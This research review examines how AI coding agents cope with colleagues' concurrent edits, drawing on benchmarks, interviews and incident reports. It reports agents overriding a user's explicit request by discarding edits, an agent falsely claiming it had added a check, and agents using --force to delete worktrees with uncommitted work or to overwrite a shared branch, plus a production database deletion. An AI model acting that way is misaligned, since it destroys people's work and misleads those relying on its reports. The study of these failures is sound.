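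The score also doesn't show whether an agent built on the person's helpful edits. An agent could delete them, write its own version and still pass the tests, even though a team would consider this a lost update.

### A correct fix above three copies of the mistake

In one of the published runs, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, and still failed. Django can display a set of forms with a "delete" box on each, and a setting removes that box from the extra blank forms. With this setting on, asking for a blank template form crashed the program, because the code compared the form's position with a number and the template has no position.

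Working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed this bug with one edit. In the other run, the software inserted a block of code directly below the faulty line. The block added a delete box to the template form, the opposite of the setting's purpose. The simulated user claimed to have fixed the bug and asked Claude to keep the change.

Claude described the message as "injected text" and ignored it. It suspected prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It then checked the faulty line, found it unchanged and repaired it correctly. But it never removed the block below. The software inserted the block twice more, and the file ended up in roughly this form:

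```
if can_delete and (can_delete_extra or (index is not None and index < initial_count)):
    add_delete_box()                  # Claude's correct fix

if can_delete and index is None and not can_delete_extra and not has_delete_box:
    add_delete_box()                  # inserted edit, present three times
```

Claude ran its own check, saw a delete box on the template form and took it for the intended behaviour. The benchmark's tests failed.

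Claude checked the file again after the first insertion, but it searched only for the line it already had in mind. Comparing the whole file with the last committed version would have revealed the extra block. The run is also artificial in one respect, since few colleagues would paste the same block into a file three times.

### Not noticing, deferring and repairing badly

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the conflicting edits but had solved it alone. GPT 5.5 classified each failure twice, and a third pass settled disagreements.

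| Why the final code failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The edit's conflicting behaviour was still active | 63.3% |
| The agent replaced the edit with something else that was wrong | 13.9% |
| The agent corrected only part of the connected code | 11.6% |
| The agent's main error was in a different part of the code | 5.5% |
| Other or unclear | 5.7% |

The two passes agreed on the main category in 93.9% of cases, but two readings by one model can share the same mistakes.

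The 63.3% measures what was left in the code, not why the agent left it there. An agent may have missed the edit, or seen it and decided to accept it. The Django run would presumably count toward this figure because the inserted block was still active, although Claude did not intend to follow the user.

In one run, GPT 5.5 noticed a person's edit, deliberately kept it and failed the task. The task was to change how Astropy, an astronomy library, converts certain arrays when adding them to a table, but the inserted edit preserved the old conversion for one type of array. GPT 5.5 found the new lines by comparing the file with the committed version and decided to build on them "without accidentally reverting anything".

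Telling agents about the edit made little difference for three of the four models in the control experiment, and MiniMax did slightly worse. This suggests that failing to notice the edit may not have been the main problem. But the message also pressured agents to keep the edit, which could have cancelled out any benefit from announcing it. Some messages were also misleading. In a MiniMax run, the simulated user took credit for a correct change that the agent had made and didn't mention the inserted lines. A neutral alert such as "this file has changed" would be a fairer test of whether noticing the edit helps.

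Software can catch some of the changes that agents miss. Liu and colleagues built a system called CONCORD that detects when a file no longer matches the copy in an agent's context. It corrects the copy if the change is small, but otherwise removes it and makes the agent read the file again. This would probably have shown Claude the extra block. GPT had already seen the edit in its run, so neither CONCORD nor a version check could have helped it decide whether the edit was right.

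Bad repairs need a different remedy. Claude Opus 4.8 removed or replaced the user's edit in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 15–18% for the two MiniMax models and DeepSeek. Its most common failure was a wrong replacement. Running more tests didn't obviously help. In a sample of runs where agents acted against the edit, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test after the last insertion. What the tests cover probably matters more than how many are run, as Claude's misread check in the Django run suggests.

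### When to defer to a colleague's edit

In SWE-Touch, the person's edits are always wrong, and the task description and hidden tests are correct by design. An agent could therefore do well by reversing every edit that conflicts with the task. Teams can't assume that their task descriptions and tests are correct. Suppose a ticket sets an export limit of 60 seconds, and a colleague changes it to 120 in the code while the agent is working. She may have made a mistake, or the team may have agreed on 120 that morning and forgotten to update the ticket. A test that expects 60 would fail in both cases.

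In the benchmark, the simulated user asks the agent to keep the edit, eventually in strong terms, and an agent that complies usually fails the task. In a team, undoing a colleague's work against her explicit request may well be a worse error than complying. She may not find out until much later, when she may already have built other work on the change.

Tan and colleagues report that Claude typically removed the edit with `git checkout` or `git stash`. Used on a whole file, `git checkout` restores an earlier version and discards every uncommitted change in the file, including a colleague's correct ones. `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside, and someone who knows to look can recover them. Both commands helped Claude's score, but in a shared folder either could cause a lost update.

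Still, keeping the edit is not always considerate. The person also asked for the bug to be fixed, and if the agent leaves a known conflict in place without telling her, she may think the job is done.

The choice depends on how likely the edit is to be right. Let *p* be that probability, *K* the cost of keeping a wrong edit, *R* the cost of reversing a right one, and *A* the cost of asking someone who knows the answer. The expected costs are:

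```
keep:      (1 − p) × K
reverse:   p × R
ask:       A
```

This example uses invented figures of 60 minutes for *K*, 90 for *R* and 10 for *A*. If an edit is equally likely to be right or wrong, keeping it loses 30 minutes on average, reversing it loses 45, and asking about it takes 10. Reversing loses the least time only when *p* is below about 11%, and keeping loses the least only when *p* is above about 83%. In SWE-Touch *p* is zero, so reversing loses no time and asking wastes it.

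An agent can take up less of a colleague's time with a question if it first finds out who made the edit and runs a test that demonstrates the conflict. It can then ask something specific, such as "the ticket has 60 seconds and you changed it to 120, which is current?" If nobody answers, it can put its own version on a separate branch and leave the colleague's lines alone. When the edit is an obvious slip, such as a misspelled name that stops the program from starting, *p* is close to zero, so the agent can fix it and tell the colleague.

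SWE-Touch gives agents little opportunity to ask the user questions. The simulated user writes only when the benchmark software tries to insert a code change, so a question would get a late answer or none, and the final score depends only on the code. Agents seldom ask outside the benchmark either. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. So users often have something to tell the agent, and they may also communicate it by editing the agent's code.

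### The strongest models and newer ones

The small losses of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 show that these models usually produce working code despite a wrong edit, at least when a fix takes about a dozen lines. GPT's loss may not be a real effect. If a task counts as solved when the model succeeded in most of its runs, GPT lost eight tasks when the edits arrived and gained seven others, while Qwen3-Coder lost 47 and gained nine. GPT 5.5 also wrote the conflicting edits, which may have made them easier or harder for it to recognise than for the other models.

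The low losses are weaker evidence that the two models keep track of a colleague's work, because an agent can pass by rewriting the critical lines without considering why someone changed them. In ten sampled runs per model, GPT acted against the user's final edit in nine and Claude in eight, even though the last message would normally have been a reason to stop. Doing so is right when the edit is certain to be wrong, but the experiment can't show whether either model would have kept a correct edit that contradicted an outdated ticket.

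Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but nobody seems to have published SWE-Touch scores for them. A model that programs better should make fewer bad repairs. It might not be better at deciding when to defer to its colleagues, though, and a more confident model could reverse more of their correct edits.

*SWE-Shift* (October 2026) is a benchmark with a better design for finding this out. It changes the circumstances of a task after the agent has started, including what the work depends on and who has authority over it. It separately scores whether the task's tests pass, whether the agent preserved what it should have left alone, and whether it made the fresh observations that the change required. In the Django run, the observation score could have shown whether Claude ever looked at the inserted block. The preservation score could penalise an agent that passes the tests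 by removing a colleague's correct work.

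## Experiments in which two agents work in parallel

Other experiments replace the human colleague with a second agent. Researchers then know exactly what each agent had to do, have a timestamped record of every message, and can repeat a task as often as they like. They can isolate how an agent responds to news of another agent's unfinished work, a problem it also faces when the news comes from a person.

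The comparison with a human team has limits. A colleague may remember last week's conflict or ask a third person for advice, while two agents in an experiment start at the same moment with no memory of earlier work and usually run on the same model. Researchers also choose tasks that conflict, so their results can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in teams. The experiments are more informative about conflicts than about duplicate work, because the two agents always have different tasks and neither is supposed to drop its own. In the export example, the right response to the chat message was to leave the ticket alone.

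### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code and each must add a different feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and they can coexist. For every pool of features, the researchers wrote a version of the code that contains all of them and passes all their tests. But the features touch the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

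Each agent sees only its own feature description and works in its own copy of the repository. The agents can message each other, and messages appear in the recipient's context at its next step, so neither has to remember to check for them. In their instructions, they are told that a merge will follow and asked to share their approach early, with exact line ranges. They know about each other from the start, as joint intentions theory requires, unlike the pair in the export example.

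When both agents have finished, software tries to combine their changes in up to three ways:

1. It attempts an ordinary merge.
2. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it keeps both sides' lines wherever they conflict.
3. If that fails too, a small language model trained for the purpose tidies up the remaining conflicts.

The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent received both features and worked alone. These success rates come from the paper's run counts:

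| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 5% |

In their summary, Khatua and colleagues report a joint success rate of 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about half the rate for one agent working alone. The same two features must pass in both conditions, so the amount of work doesn't explain the gap.

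Programming ability doesn't explain all of the failures either. In the conference version of October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints, with separate copies of the code and only messages between them, solved 9 out of 10 tasks, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents.

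On 46 tasks from three feature sets, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that can fail. If failures were independent and the features equally hard, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that having more partners itself causes failures. However, the subset is small, and its tasks were much easier than average for two agents.

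### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message tool. Messages made textual conflicts less common for four of the five models, but they didn't significantly raise any model's success rate.

The three merge methods explain part of this. With messages, the share of GPT-5 pairs that passed after an ordinary merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4%, but pairs with and without messages both reached 27.9% once the software had also tried the other two methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ordinary merge rate rose from 12.3% to 16.7%, but the final rate was 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. Evidently, software could have settled many of the conflicts that the agents avoided by messaging each other.

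The rest of the explanation is the difference between what Khatua and colleagues call spatial and semantic coordination. Two agents coordinate spatially when they agree who will change which lines, and semantically when they agree on the names, values and behaviour that both their changes rely on. Dividing up the lines prevents textual conflicts but not semantic ones.

One pair worked on Jinja2, a library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` function groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" would fall into the same group. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the function's opening lines.

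The agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about files and line numbers. They settled on lines 1161 to 1230 and on who would go first. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 also put agent 1's option into its own copy, but it reported the opposite default:

```
agent 1's code:    case_sensitive = False
agent 2's report:  case_sensitive = True
```

Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues think a single message stating the default and the reason for it would have prevented the failure.

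The same thing could happen with exports. Suppose the colleague and the agent agree that she will edit the export function and the agent will edit the page that waits for it. If she allows an export 120 seconds and the page times out after 30, their changes will merge without a conflict, but customers will still see failures.

### A plan in the first message

Of the runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% ended in a textual conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific lines (32.6 on average, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts) and fewer questions per plan.

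Early plans are correlated with fewer conflicts, but the agents chose whether to send one, so this doesn't show that agents should always begin with a plan. A task that divides neatly is easier to plan and also less likely to produce a conflict. Models that plan early may also be better at other parts of the job. Khatua and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty and found significantly fewer conflicts with early plans in seven of eight difficulty bands. However, they measured difficulty by how often single agents solved the task, not by how entangled its two features were.

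CooperBench's later *team harness ablation report* linked a similar habit to more conflicts. Pairs that declared early who owned what had conflicts in 81% of runs, compared with 71% for the rest. Unlike the earlier pairs, these had one agent as lead, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Perhaps agents discuss ownership most when their features overlap most. To find out whether planning helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some pairs to plan first and leave the others alone.

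### Agents that knew and carried on

To learn why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly described its work, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its partner couldn't check | 32% |
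| Communication | An agent left a question unanswered or didn't share what its partner needed | 26% |

With only 50 runs, the true share of expectation failures could be from about 29% to 56%, and assigning the categories required judgement. Still, the results suggest that lack of information was often not the main problem.

In one run, agent A was adding a data type for GUIDs, a kind of identifier, while agent B was adding one for a kind of hash. A's pattern included the curly braces around the GUID. A warned B that putting the section heading and A's type on B's branch would create a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including the heading and both types. The merged code kept B's version of A's type, which had no braces, and A's tests failed.

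B's reply repeats the details of the warning, so B had it in its context. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) treats the exchange as one agent disregarding another, which a human colleague would find insulting. B may instead have been trying to avoid a merge conflict by adding the same lines as A. Branches with identical new lines can merge without a conflict, but B would have needed A's exact text.

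Khatua and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they did not test. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, because users sometimes try to mislead the models. When agents work in separate copies of the code, an agent can't check anything its partner reports, so it may rely on the code it can see instead.

Commitment failures show that trusting a partner also carries risks. In another run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. Khatua and colleagues recommend giving a partner something it can verify, such as the exact first line of a function. *Claim Plane*, a study partly prompted by CooperBench, uses software to control what each agent may edit (*Claim Plane*, 2026).

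### Two requests from people who have not spoken

In CooperBench, the agents are told that they have a partner. But in a large company, two developers may each have an agent work on the same code without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents 155 tasks that reproduce this situation. Each pairs a real programming task with a second request that a different developer might plausibly make.

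In the 70 "complementary" tasks, the two halves have to fit together. They wouldn't fit if, for example, one agent wrote a lookup function that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary. In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code, and merging two correct solutions doesn't work. Despite the name, a single solution can satisfy both requests.

One contradictory task concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that decides whether a name is valid. One request tightens the rules, and the other adds an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. When two agents worked in parallel, one rewrote the body of the function and the other added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no way of combining them passed both sets. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the task when one agent had both requests and when agents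 took turns in any order, but never when they worked in parallel.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), weighted roughly by price and scaled so that one agent doing both requests costs 1.00.

| Condition | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
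|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Turns: A, then B | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Turns: A, then B, with edit history | 50% | 1.25 | 77% | 1.15 |
| Turns: A, B, A, B | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
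| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The agents had to communicate at set points by exchanging plans before starting, reporting each significant change, and comparing assumptions before finishing. Mediratta and colleagues call this synchronization.

Better programming would not have closed the gap. In another condition, each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request as it worked. Each agent's code passed its own tests on 98% of contradictory tasks, but the combined code passed on only 38%. A single agent given both requests and both sets of tests passed on 98%.

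### Taking turns

When agent B started from agent A's finished code, the pair solved 54% of contradictory tasks, compared with 16% when they worked in parallel, and used almost the same number of tokens. Giving each agent a second turn used considerably more tokens and did not significantly improve the results. Mediratta and colleagues also tested three open-weight models, each in two agent programs, on all 155 tasks. On the contradictory tasks, these models solved an average of 60% with one agent, 60% with two agents taking turns and 19% with two working in parallel.

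Token cost doesn't include waiting time. A queue may be acceptable for one colleague and one agent, but Mediratta and colleagues point out that it becomes impractical when hundreds of developers work in one repository.

Access to the edit history did not help, and in some ways made things worse. Some agents could read the history of who had changed what, while others saw only the files as the previous agent had left them. Agents with the history removed at least half the lines the previous agent had just added in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents without it. When each agent had two turns, one agent removed the other's lines and the other put them back in 39% of runs with the history and 15% without.

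Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to discourage this. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the logged edits with their own request and mistook them for a failed attempt to fulfil that request. Without the log, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. The log showed them that someone had changed the code, but they couldn't see the request behind the change. The developers Grinter studied, by contrast, could explain their reasons to each other in person.

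In these overwrites, unlike the lost update in the export example, the agent could see the other agent's lines when it removed them, so a version check would not have stopped it.

### Messages that agents read too late

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 26% of contradictory tasks when told that another agent existed and 16% when not told, but the difference is only five tasks out of 50 and could be chance. The downloadable models averaged 19% either way. Exchanging messages brought them small but fairly consistent gains over only knowing of each other, from 19% to 24% on contradictory tasks and from 58% to 66% on complementary ones. The messages also raised the cost on contradictory tasks by about a third.

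With set points, Claude did best when each agent had its own inbox for messages instead of a shared file. It then solved 32% of contradictory tasks, twice its rate when unaware, but at more than twice the cost of one agent. The improvement over the shared file was not statistically significant.

The logs of Claude's conversations help explain why messages achieved so little. Most agents sent a message before they began editing, but recipients had to run a command to read it, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They read about a fifth of messages before their first edit and left about a third unread. Even when an agent announced its plan early, its partner had usually started editing before reading the message.

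Agreement did not guarantee success either. On contradictory tasks, 59% of pairs agreed on specific names, designs or who would edit what. Of those pairs, 61% still produced a merge conflict, often because both agents then edited the same function. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other.

Pairs did much better when each agent also received its partner's request, solving 56% of contradictory tasks, close to the 62% that a single agent solved. In 85% of these conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. These pairs succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

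Knowing the partner's request may not explain the whole improvement. The instructions in this condition also told agents that a merge would follow and that both requests had to work afterwards, and they provided a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply. The other parallel conditions had none of this. The result suggests that an agent in a team needs to know what a colleague is trying to achieve, not only that she is working nearby, but it doesn't measure the effect of that knowledge alone.

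Mediratta and colleagues confirm the main CooperBench findings that two agents working in parallel do worse than one, and that letting them message each other closes little of the gap. The two studies differ on what goes wrong with the messages. Khatua and colleagues found that many in CooperBench were vague, repetitive or false. In the later study, 88% of the conversations on contradictory tasks dealt with the right piece of code, and the problems were when agents read messages and what they did next. Messages may have improved because the later study used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in the original CooperBench paper. Late reading can't explain both sets of results, because CooperBench delivered every message automatically.

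### CooperBench with newer models

In May 2026, the CooperBench project reran all the tasks with GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). This time the agents shared a Git repository, so each could fetch the other's code. Two equal partners passed 51% of tasks, one agent working alone passed 56%, and a team of two with a lead agent passed 61%. The lead combined both agents' work, and the two also had a task list and a shared space for showing each other code.

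GPT-5.5 came much closer to the single-agent rate than the original pairs had, probably in large part because of shared code. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, pairs that could only exchange messages passed 27%, compared with 51% for one agent and 56% for pairs with shared Git. The project treats differences of up to about 7 points on this set as noise, so these results can't show whether two agents sharing code do better than one. With a different agent program, pairs sharing code passed only 42%, well below the 56% for one agent (CooperBench, 2026).

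Sharing code also created a new way to fail. In 32% of all pairs with shared Git, both agents ended up with identical code because they had fetched each other's changes and settled on one feature's solution, losing the other feature. Agents still disagreed about what to build. In one run of 50 team tasks, 22 merged without a conflict and then failed, in some cases because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways.

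The lead's team depended heavily on seeing work in progress. It passed 31 of the 50 tasks with all its tools, 20 without the task list, and 15 without the shared space. Parallel work saved little time on features this small. Across all the tasks, equal partners typically finished in 3 minutes 26 seconds and a single agent in 3 minutes 50 seconds. The lead's team took 4 minutes 23 seconds because the lead had to combine the results.

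*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that two agents did worse than one. On a set of 47 tasks, one agent solved 26, and ordinary pairs of equal partners solved fewer. For their own run of the full benchmark, Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could have solved those tasks, the original success rates are all too low, but two agents still did worse than one. Du and colleagues also tried pairs with working rules enforced by software, such as a required review before certain changes could go in. Unlike the ordinary pairs, these did not fall behind the single agent. They solved 28 of the 47 tasks, though a lead of two tasks is too small to mean much.

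## Interviews and incident reports from workplaces

In the experiments, each agent had a defined task and finished it fairly quickly. An agent that stays in a team's chat and documents for months has to work out which records still apply and which conversations it should act on. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent at Google and the trouble it had.

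### An agent with a colleague's access

Team Agent, as the study calls it, had its own account, so teams could share folders, documents, code repositories and bug trackers with it as they would with a new colleague. A team administrator chose its default access, and members could add files. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory. People could tag the agent with a request, but it also acted unprompted. It could file bugs after reading a chat discussion, schedule meetings, write up ideas and point out work that departed from earlier decisions. The developers made it very proactive, partly to see how teams would react.

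More than 20 teams used the agent over five months, and it produced over 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, three researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers. Four interviewees had used the agent for five months and four for a week. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of it.

Some of the agent's developers wrote the study with researchers from the same company who had no part in building the agent. Only the researchers chose the participants, analysed the interviews and decided how to frame the paper. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations, and reviewed the paper once it was written. This is a reasonable safeguard, although the company was still studying its own product with its own employees. Many of the findings are unflattering, so the developers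 don't seem to have softened them much.

### Records without their status

Six of the failures that participants described concern the shared work state.

| What the agent did | What it could read | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cited old or speculative notes as fact | The notes | Whether the team still stood by them |
| Flagged differences between versions of a document as contradictions | The versions | That one had developed from another |
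| Created documents from informal brainstorming | The chat | That nobody wanted a record |
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster | The team folder and a chat about the poster | That the poster's author wasn't ready to show it |
| Tagged a vice president in 16 bugs | The vice president's connection to the team | That an executive wouldn't be working on individual bugs |
| Reacted to messages with emojis | The conversation | What a reaction meant to that team |

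The old notes are a different problem from the stale read in the export example. Team Agent could have had the current text of a file, but that text no longer reflected the team's thinking. One participant called such files "snapshots in time". Neither rereading them nor checking their version would have revealed the problem. The agent needed to know what Lindley and colleagues call a record's status, which a colleague often knows from having written the note or attended the meeting where the team dropped the idea.

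The false contradictions wasted people's time. One participant said the agent had left a batch of document comments saying that passages were wrong or needed updating. The next day, developers interrupted their work to deal with a string of notifications, which "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". When the agent made a series of mistaken edits to a document, the software gave people no easy way to separate its changes from everyone else's and undo them.

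Another participant said the brainstorming produced "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read". These documents could make the first problem worse, because an agent that treats every file as current may later cite its own write-up of an idea the team never adopted.

A team folder contained a poster that was still in progress. When a colleague asked how it was going, the poster's author replied that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link, and the author had to explain that the poster wasn't ready. Everything the agent had read was accurate and up to date, but it didn't have the author's permission to share the poster, which it could have asked for in a private message.

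### When an agent's reply looks like a claim

People couldn't interpret Team Agent's emoji reactions, just as an agent may misread a team's. One participant said that the reactions could "muddle the waters", because among colleagues a reaction can mean that somebody has noticed a message or dealt with it.

Another participant described a "bystander effect" in threads where someone had asked for help. Once the agent had reacted, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it", even though the agent wasn't helping. This is the reverse of duplicate work, since everyone thinks somebody else has the task and nobody does it. In the export example, an agent could have caused this by reacting to the bug report with an eyes emoji when it had only read the report and had no plan to fix anything.

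The agent's presence also affected what people wrote where it could read. One participant's team moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels without the agent, and another participant suspected that their team was using its chat less. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to keep the agent from reading it. For privacy, the developers had also kept one-to-one conversations out of the agent's context for group chats. These protections are sensible, but they hide some of the team's work state. If the colleague in the export example had told such an agent privately that she was fixing the bug, the agent couldn't have used that information when someone raised the bug in the group.

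### What participants gained

The same broad access sometimes helped the agent recover work that the team had lost track of. One engineer had posted a design document in chat, where it went unnoticed for a month. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, the agent found this one, and the lead approved it. The agent also messaged the engineer privately to say that their work had drifted from the team's plan, which the engineer appreciated. To write that message, the agent had to compare current work with earlier records, much as it did when it produced the false contradictions.

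Some participants both praised and criticized the agent. The one who described the morning of needless comments also called it a "lifesaver". Another complained that it "polluted" documents, but credited it with finding a bug in a way they thought no person would have tried. The participants spoke from memory, and Qadri and colleagues did not measure the time saved or lost, so the interviews can't show whether teams were better off overall. The interviews also come from one company whose staff are unusually willing to experiment, and a less patient team might have removed the agent before anyone learned this much. They are still good evidence of how an agent with plenty of access can misjudge a team's work.

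### Whether people can keep track of agents

People also need to know what agents are doing, which gets harder when one person runs several at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who often work this way. Eleven of them divided tasks so that their agents would not touch each other's output. One participant found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling it took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Another returned to a session and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do.

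Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs beside a developer's usual coding agents. Before work starts, a language model flags tickets that would change the same file or depend on another's result, then proposes an order, which the developer can revise. While the agents work, the tool saves and summarises their conversations, and a dashboard shows which tasks are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

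Sixteen developers at the company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with it and up to 20 on another without it, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and project. Without ParallelPilot, participants could open several GitHub Copilot sessions, create worktrees and keep notes. Each project had six tickets, including two that changed the same file and two where one depended on the other. Participants rated the statements below from 1 to 7. The last column applies the study's own threshold after correcting for the number of measures tested.

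| Measure | Without the tool | With ParallelPilot | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed attention | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Found it took mental effort to track every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not |
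| Felt that agents' work overlapped or conflicted | 3.06 | 2.13 | Narrowly not |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Participants said they became much better at telling when an agent needed them, but not at steering it. In terms of Endsley's three levels, the dashboard seems to have helped them perceive the agents' state more than comprehend it. Some thought that using the tool had somewhat reduced their understanding. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agents were doing, and a third described relying on the overview as "giving up my internal representation".

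The gain in completed tickets may be smaller or larger than the figures suggest. Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with the tool, which limits the gain the study could measure. Six of the eight who used the tool first also said they applied what they had learned from it when working without it, which would narrow the gap further. But nobody had to review or merge the code, which is when many conflicts are found, so the figures may also overstate the gain. Long and colleagues did not measure how well participants understood the code or spotted mistakes in it. They also tested the tool as a whole, so the benefit could have come from the planning, the dashboard or both.

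For a team, the bigger limitation is that each participant watched only agents they had started themselves. In the export example, a dashboard like this could have shown the person who started the agent that it was editing the design document, but the colleague whose edit was about to disappear wouldn't have seen the dashboard.

### The lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*

Incident reports tend to describe disasters rather than the everyday annoyances that come up in interviews. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The newspaper cited unnamed sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

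TV4, the channel due to broadcast the show, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again, and TV4 postponed it to 2027. Although the denial relies on TV4's own investigation, the original claim came from anonymous sources, so there is no good reason to count this as an agent failure.

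### Three accounts from the people affected

A developer writing for Mergify, a company that makes software for merging code, describes asking Claude Code to clean up unused worktrees. It deleted 29, along with the developer's uncommitted work. Git normally refuses to delete a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the command includes `--force`, which the agent had used. Afterwards, the agent correctly reassured the developer that the branches still existed, but this didn't help because a branch holds only committed work.

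Claude Code should have looked for unfinished changes in each worktree and shown the developer the list before deleting anything. "Unused" could mean that a worktree's changes had already been merged, or only that nobody had opened it that week. Uncommitted changes were the best available sign that someone might come back to it. The developer could have stopped the command, since Claude Code displayed it and asked for approval, but had got into the habit of approving everything. That habit is common, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such requests.

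Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of a near miss. Claude tried to push its changes to the shared copy of a repository, and Git rejected the push, which often means that the shared copy contains something the sender hasn't seen. Claude immediately tried again with `--force`, which replaces the shared branch with the sender's version. It should have fetched the shared branch and looked at what had changed. The forced push did no damage because it replaced only Claude's own commit, and the developer was the only person pushing to the repository. If a teammate had pushed a commit in the meantime, the forced push could have caused a lost update.

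The third case affected a service that other people used. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning to work with data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes how an agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases, and deleted the systems behind the community's course platform. Fortune (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop that left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. As a result, the intended cleanup erased the live database.

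The missing check was comparing the deletion list with what was actually running. Some earlier decisions had made the mistake more dangerous. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Grigorev had put a second website on the same infrastructure against Claude's advice. The deletion also removed the snapshots, saved copies meant for recovery, but Grigorev later got the database back. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility and argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

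### Misread work, plain mistakes and excessive access

In all three cases, a correct picture of the work would probably have prevented the loss on its own, and so would narrower permissions. The agent would have had a reason to stop if it had known which worktrees held unfinished changes, what was on the shared branch or which database was live. If it had been unable to use `--force` or delete a live database, it would have had to stop whatever it believed.

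None of the three incidents quite matches the export problem. The worktrees held work by the developer who had asked for the cleanup, and Claude force-pushed over its own commit. Grigorev's agent was wrong about which system was live, and no colleague's activity was involved. The worktree case is the closest, because the agent destroyed somebody's unfinished work.

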